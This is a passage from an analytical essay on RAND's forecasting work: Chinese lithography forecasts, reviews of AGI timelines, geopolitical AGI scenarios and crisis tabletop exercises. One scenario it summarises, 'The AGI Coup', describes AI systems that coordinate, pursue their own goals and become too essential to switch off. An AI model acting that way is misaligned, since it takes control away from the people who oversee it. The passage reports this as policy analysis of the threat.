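| How long ASML took from a similar machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

From these ranges, the AI Futures Project settled on the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. Those dates do not directly contradict the forecasts of either RAND group because the milestones differ, most importantly for DUV. The AI Futures Project judges the Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025 to be about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped the first model in its main DUV line two years after that, so at ASML's pace China would have an equivalent in 2027. If that machine were fast enough, it could meet RFI's criteria at least six years before the AI Futures Project's milestone, so the wording of the milestone matters a great deal even with a throughput threshold.

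The change of milestone matters less for EUV. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, three years before TSMC used EUV to make 5-nanometre chips. Subtracting three years from the earliest date in the table gives 2034, still well past RFI's deadline. The crowd's 45% forecast therefore looks much too high, unless China moves far faster than ASML did.

It might, because China knows which designs worked, it has hired former ASML engineers, and the state is paying. AI could also speed up some of the research. But Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines, which are hard to improve without time in a working factory. The AI Futures Project's estimates rest almost entirely on the history of one company, so they are better as a starting point than as a forecast.

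The complaint about missing reasoning is only partly right, because RFI's forecasters did write rationales, though the quality varied. In one rationale on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, a forecaster asked whether China might skip DUV and copy ASML's newest EUV machine, and admitted to not knowing whether that would be much harder. The background to RFI's own EUV question made clear that it would be. A reader who wanted an argument supported by dates and data would have learned more from the AI Futures Project.

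### Other ways into RAND's work

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's review of 2024 included the lithography project among several collaborations, but it mostly described plans and named no finished publication for any project. The team working on Russian propaganda received a one-year outlook for Germany, and Marie Jones, RFI's co-director, planned to use the African forecasts in published commentaries.

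RFI later asked about a bioengineered epidemic, but RAND does not seem to have published a report that uses the crowd's answer. Officials may have used forecasts that were never published. The review says that one government client was using them to raise awareness of unlikely but serious events, but outsiders cannot check this.

People also brought forecasting into RAND. RFI wanted its adjuncts to show analysts how to build regularly updated forecasts into research, and one adjunct, Scott Eastman, expected to learn from RAND's specialists in return. According to RAND, Chris Adams, the analyst from the staff tournament, starts from historical data and then adjusts for current conditions. That method would suit much ordinary policy analysis. RAND has also published advice on forecasting for other institutions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*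 (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends forecasting as a supplement to the methods intelligence analysts already use.

Lennart Heim, the specialist in AI's computing needs, had been forecasting since the days of Foretell. Heim told RAND in an interview that forecasting had shown the growing importance of computing power before Nvidia's share price did. Heim also argued that export controls rest on two predictions: that AI will keep needing computing power and that the hardware will improve. Heim later gave the AI Futures Project feedback on its lithography article.

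Jordan Despanie moved in the other direction, from Pro Forecaster to RAND fellow, and worked on how AI might help people misuse biology. Despanie told RAND that forecasting played an "outsized role" in this work, which involved imagining how different attackers might use the technology. Jones conducted both interviews to promote forecasting among RAND's staff, so they are not neutral evidence. Neither interview mentions a RAND report that relied on a crowd forecast. Despanie describes a habit of checking for bias, especially the temptation to assume that an attacker would think like a pharmaceutical scientist.

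## How RAND's other reports on advanced AI look ahead

Several RAND reports from 2025 and 2026 are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a subject RFI's AI questions barely covered. For one, researchers reviewed other people's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. For others, they described imagined futures or asked officials to act out a crisis.

### A review of AGI forecasts

In March 2026, CAST, RAND's main centre for AI research, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of how far decision-makers can trust AGI forecasts. The review defined AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the text from the researchers' outlines. The researchers then checked and revised it, removing references to papers that did not exist. RFI, which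 is in the same division, did not let its forecasters submit rationales written by chatbots.

The review covers surveys of AI researchers, crowd forecasts, trends in AI performance, and models based on computing power. The best-known of these models, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, draws on the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AGI, then estimates when that much will be available. The median forecast dates from several sources have moved earlier.

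| Source | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, on machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers, on full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, on AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Biological Anchors | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2040 (in 2022) |

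The rows are not directly comparable. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others, and the researchers' answers were more than two years old when RAND published the review. The median answers to the two similar-sounding survey questions are 69 years apart.

Sarma and colleagues considered the shift a strong signal because it appeared in several independent methods. But they also warned that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If $k$ equally reliable methods have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

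$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

fully independent ones. With three methods and a correlation of 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, that is 1.25. One of their supporting sources was what they called an "independent European policy assessment", which put AGI between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND (2025) published that assessment itself, with the Centre for Future Generations, and it drew on expert surveys and capability trends too.

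The review is perhaps too cautious on another point. Some earlier research had found that experts tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Sarma and colleagues noted that the 2023 median, 2047, was still within that range and left open whether the pattern had been broken. But the 2022 median was 38 years away, outside that range. If researchers had simply named the same distance each time, the date would have moved one year later between the surveys. It moved 13 years earlier, so something else changed their answers, though not necessarily good evidence.

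Even if forecasters all used the same definition of AGI, they would still disagree about whether more computing power and data will be enough to reach it, how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research, and how quickly the economy will adopt it. Because adoption could take years, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

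The review's most serious criticism is that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived. Small teams also built the influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommended frequent forecasting tournaments about AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would show who was accurate and whose longer-range forecasts deserved more weight.

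RFI could have run such a tournament because it already had the platform, the scoring system and the Pro Forecasters. But the review does not mention RFI or its predecessor INFER, although it thanks Matan Chorev and Jim Mitre, the current and previous heads of the division that housed RFI. It cites crowd forecasts from Metaculus, the prediction market Manifold and a small team called Samotsvety. The review makes no visible use of RFI's work, perhaps because RFI's archive has no forecast of when AGI will arrive.

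RFI's forecasters might not have been the best people to forecast AI either. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. RFI had selected its Pros on questions mostly about politics and war, so their skill might not have carried over to AI.

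### Eight futures without probabilities

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) described eight scenarios for how AGI might change the balance of power between countries, sorted by who develops AGI and who gains from it. They defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and assumed that it was possible and would transform the world. They drafted scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised them.

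| Who develops AGI | US gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Cost explains much of the difference between the futures in the top row. In Cold War 2, many actors could in principle get what they need to build AGI, but building it is so expensive that only the US and China manage to compete. In The Wild Frontier, building AGI is cheap, so companies, criminals and small states all have it, and governments cannot cope with the results.

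The two futures in which the US gains differ mainly in whether AI helps attackers or defenders. In the first, defences keep pace with attacks, so the US can let companies and allies use AGI widely. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than fixing them, and the US government takes direct control. In The AGI Coup, people lose control to AI systems that a few companies rush out. These systems coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become too essential to switch off.

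Pavel and colleagues concluded that centralisation was perhaps the most crucial factor. Experts regularly raised it in the interviews, which supports this conclusion, but the table cannot support it because all four outcomes appear in both rows. Centralisation matters to the outcome only if it changes the odds. It would matter a great deal if, for instance, the US gained power in 60% of centralised futures and 30% of decentralised ones. Pavel and colleagues gave no such odds. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood and stated that none was a prediction. Their main text cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers but no crowd forecast.

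Neither of the futures in the last column clearly describes a halt. In The Corked Bottle, the US and China sign a treaty to restrict AGI after a serious accident, then secretly go on funding it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears it is falling behind for good, and it may threaten Taiwan, but the scenario never describes AI development stopping. Anyone writing resolution criteria for "AGI development is halted" would have noticed the problem, because RFI's staff could not have scored either scenario as a clear Yes.

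This work comes closest to RAND's research on competition with China when it discusses export controls. Pavel and colleagues treated controls on chips as a way for the US to limit how many actors can build AGI. Their example was the January 2025 rule on AI exports, often called the diffusion framework. They cited Lennart Heim's RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, in which he asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. After the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, RFI's question about new controls was directly relevant to whether the US would use export controls this way again.

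### Officials act out a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin after something has gone wrong. Players act as senior US officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and someone playing the National Security Advisor guides the discussion. According to RAND, they work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. Each scenario is meant to be both an emergency and a sign that much more powerful AI is coming.

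Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists, about 12 in each. Participants had to decide how the US should respond to a hypothetical pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create.

RFI asked its forecasters how likely a bioengineered epidemic was. They could answer without considering who would order vaccines, whom the president should call first or whether the government could restrict an AI model already in use. Players in an exercise have to face these problems, and may find that nobody has the authority or information to solve them. The script assumes the epidemic, though, so they learn nothing about how likely one is.

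Running a scenario several times shows whether one group's advice was unusual. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another scenario. But people in the same room influence one another, so ten runs of Viral Uplift are closer to ten independent observations than to 119.

The results can also show which forecasts matter. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Sarma and colleagues add that the players' advice varied greatly with how much time they thought they had and how they defined AGI. It is therefore worth asking forecasters how much time is left, since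 their estimates could change the advice.

RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

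In a RAND newsletter, Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, presents the exercises as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. They do provide feedback on plans and procedures, for example by revealing that two departments each expect the other to act. But they cannot show whether RAND's script was realistic, because the participants are only reacting to it.

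### What a probability adds

A probability forecast can be scored against what happens, but a scenario such as RAND's The Wild Frontier cannot, because RAND offered it only as a possibility. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If AI solves one by then, the 81% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.07 and the 30% forecast gets 0.98. If it doesn't, they get 1.31 and 0.18. Either way, the group with the lower score gets slightly more weight for its next forecast.

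Probabilities also help with deciding how much to spend. Suppose a programme costs $C$ a year and would prevent damage worth $D$ if a certain disaster happened. On average it pays for itself if the yearly probability of the disaster is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{D}.$$

A $1 billion programme that would prevent $200 billion of damage from an engineered epidemic is worth its cost if the chance of such an epidemic is above 0.5% a year. An exercise might show that officials would act too slowly for the programme to prevent that much damage, which would raise the threshold. Forecasters would estimate whether the real probability is above the threshold.

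Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. But "plausible" is a rough judgment of probability, and a planner with a limited budget has to choose among many plausible disasters. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that an appeal to catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

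Their advice is more convincing for very rare events. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, decades could pass without an epidemic whoever is right. Yet only the 1% figure would justify the programme in the example above. Planners may then do better to look for measures that would be useful in many different crises, and exercises can help them find these.

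### Combining forecasts with scenarios

RAND has proposed using forecasting together with scenario planning. Stebbins and colleagues want US intelligence analysts to add forecasting, with carefully designed questions and numerical statements of uncertainty, to the structured analytic techniques they already use. These techniques include scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which a group takes the adversary's side or attacks the prevailing view. Stebbins and colleagues present forecasting as compatible with the standards that intelligence agencies already follow.

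Scenarios can supply forecasting questions. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners list what a plan takes for granted and then choose signposts, events that would show an assumption failing. A signpost with a date and resolution criteria is a forecasting question. The Wild Frontier scenario, for example, assumes that export controls fail and that new producers soon learn to make advanced chips. RFI's late-2024 forecast on Chinese chip-making machines already partly tested that assumption.

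Sarma and colleagues also wanted forecasters to answer conditional questions about how a forecast would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is of little help to an official who wants to know whether a policy would change that chance. RFI's AI questions did not include such conditions.

Conditional questions can easily mislead, though. In a hypothetical case, China's chip industry is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and the US imposes new controls 80% of the time if progress is quick and 20% if it is slow. Whether progress is quick or slow, the controls cut China's chance of building an advanced machine by ten percentage points.

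| China's progress | Chance of a machine without controls | Chance of a machine with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60% | 50% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% |

A forecaster who knew all this and answered the two conditional questions correctly would give

$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{controls}) = 0.8(0.5) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.42$$

$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{no controls}) = 0.2(0.6) + 0.8(0.2) = 0.28 .$$

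Controls hold China back, and the first figure is higher only because the US tends to impose them when China is already doing well. An official could wrongly conclude from that figure that controls help China.

Scenarios can avoid this problem. If the forecaster gives separate answers for quick and slow progress, the ten-point reduction is visible in both. This works only if the scenarios capture whatever leads the government to act. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because the forecaster gives four probabilities and events can test only one.
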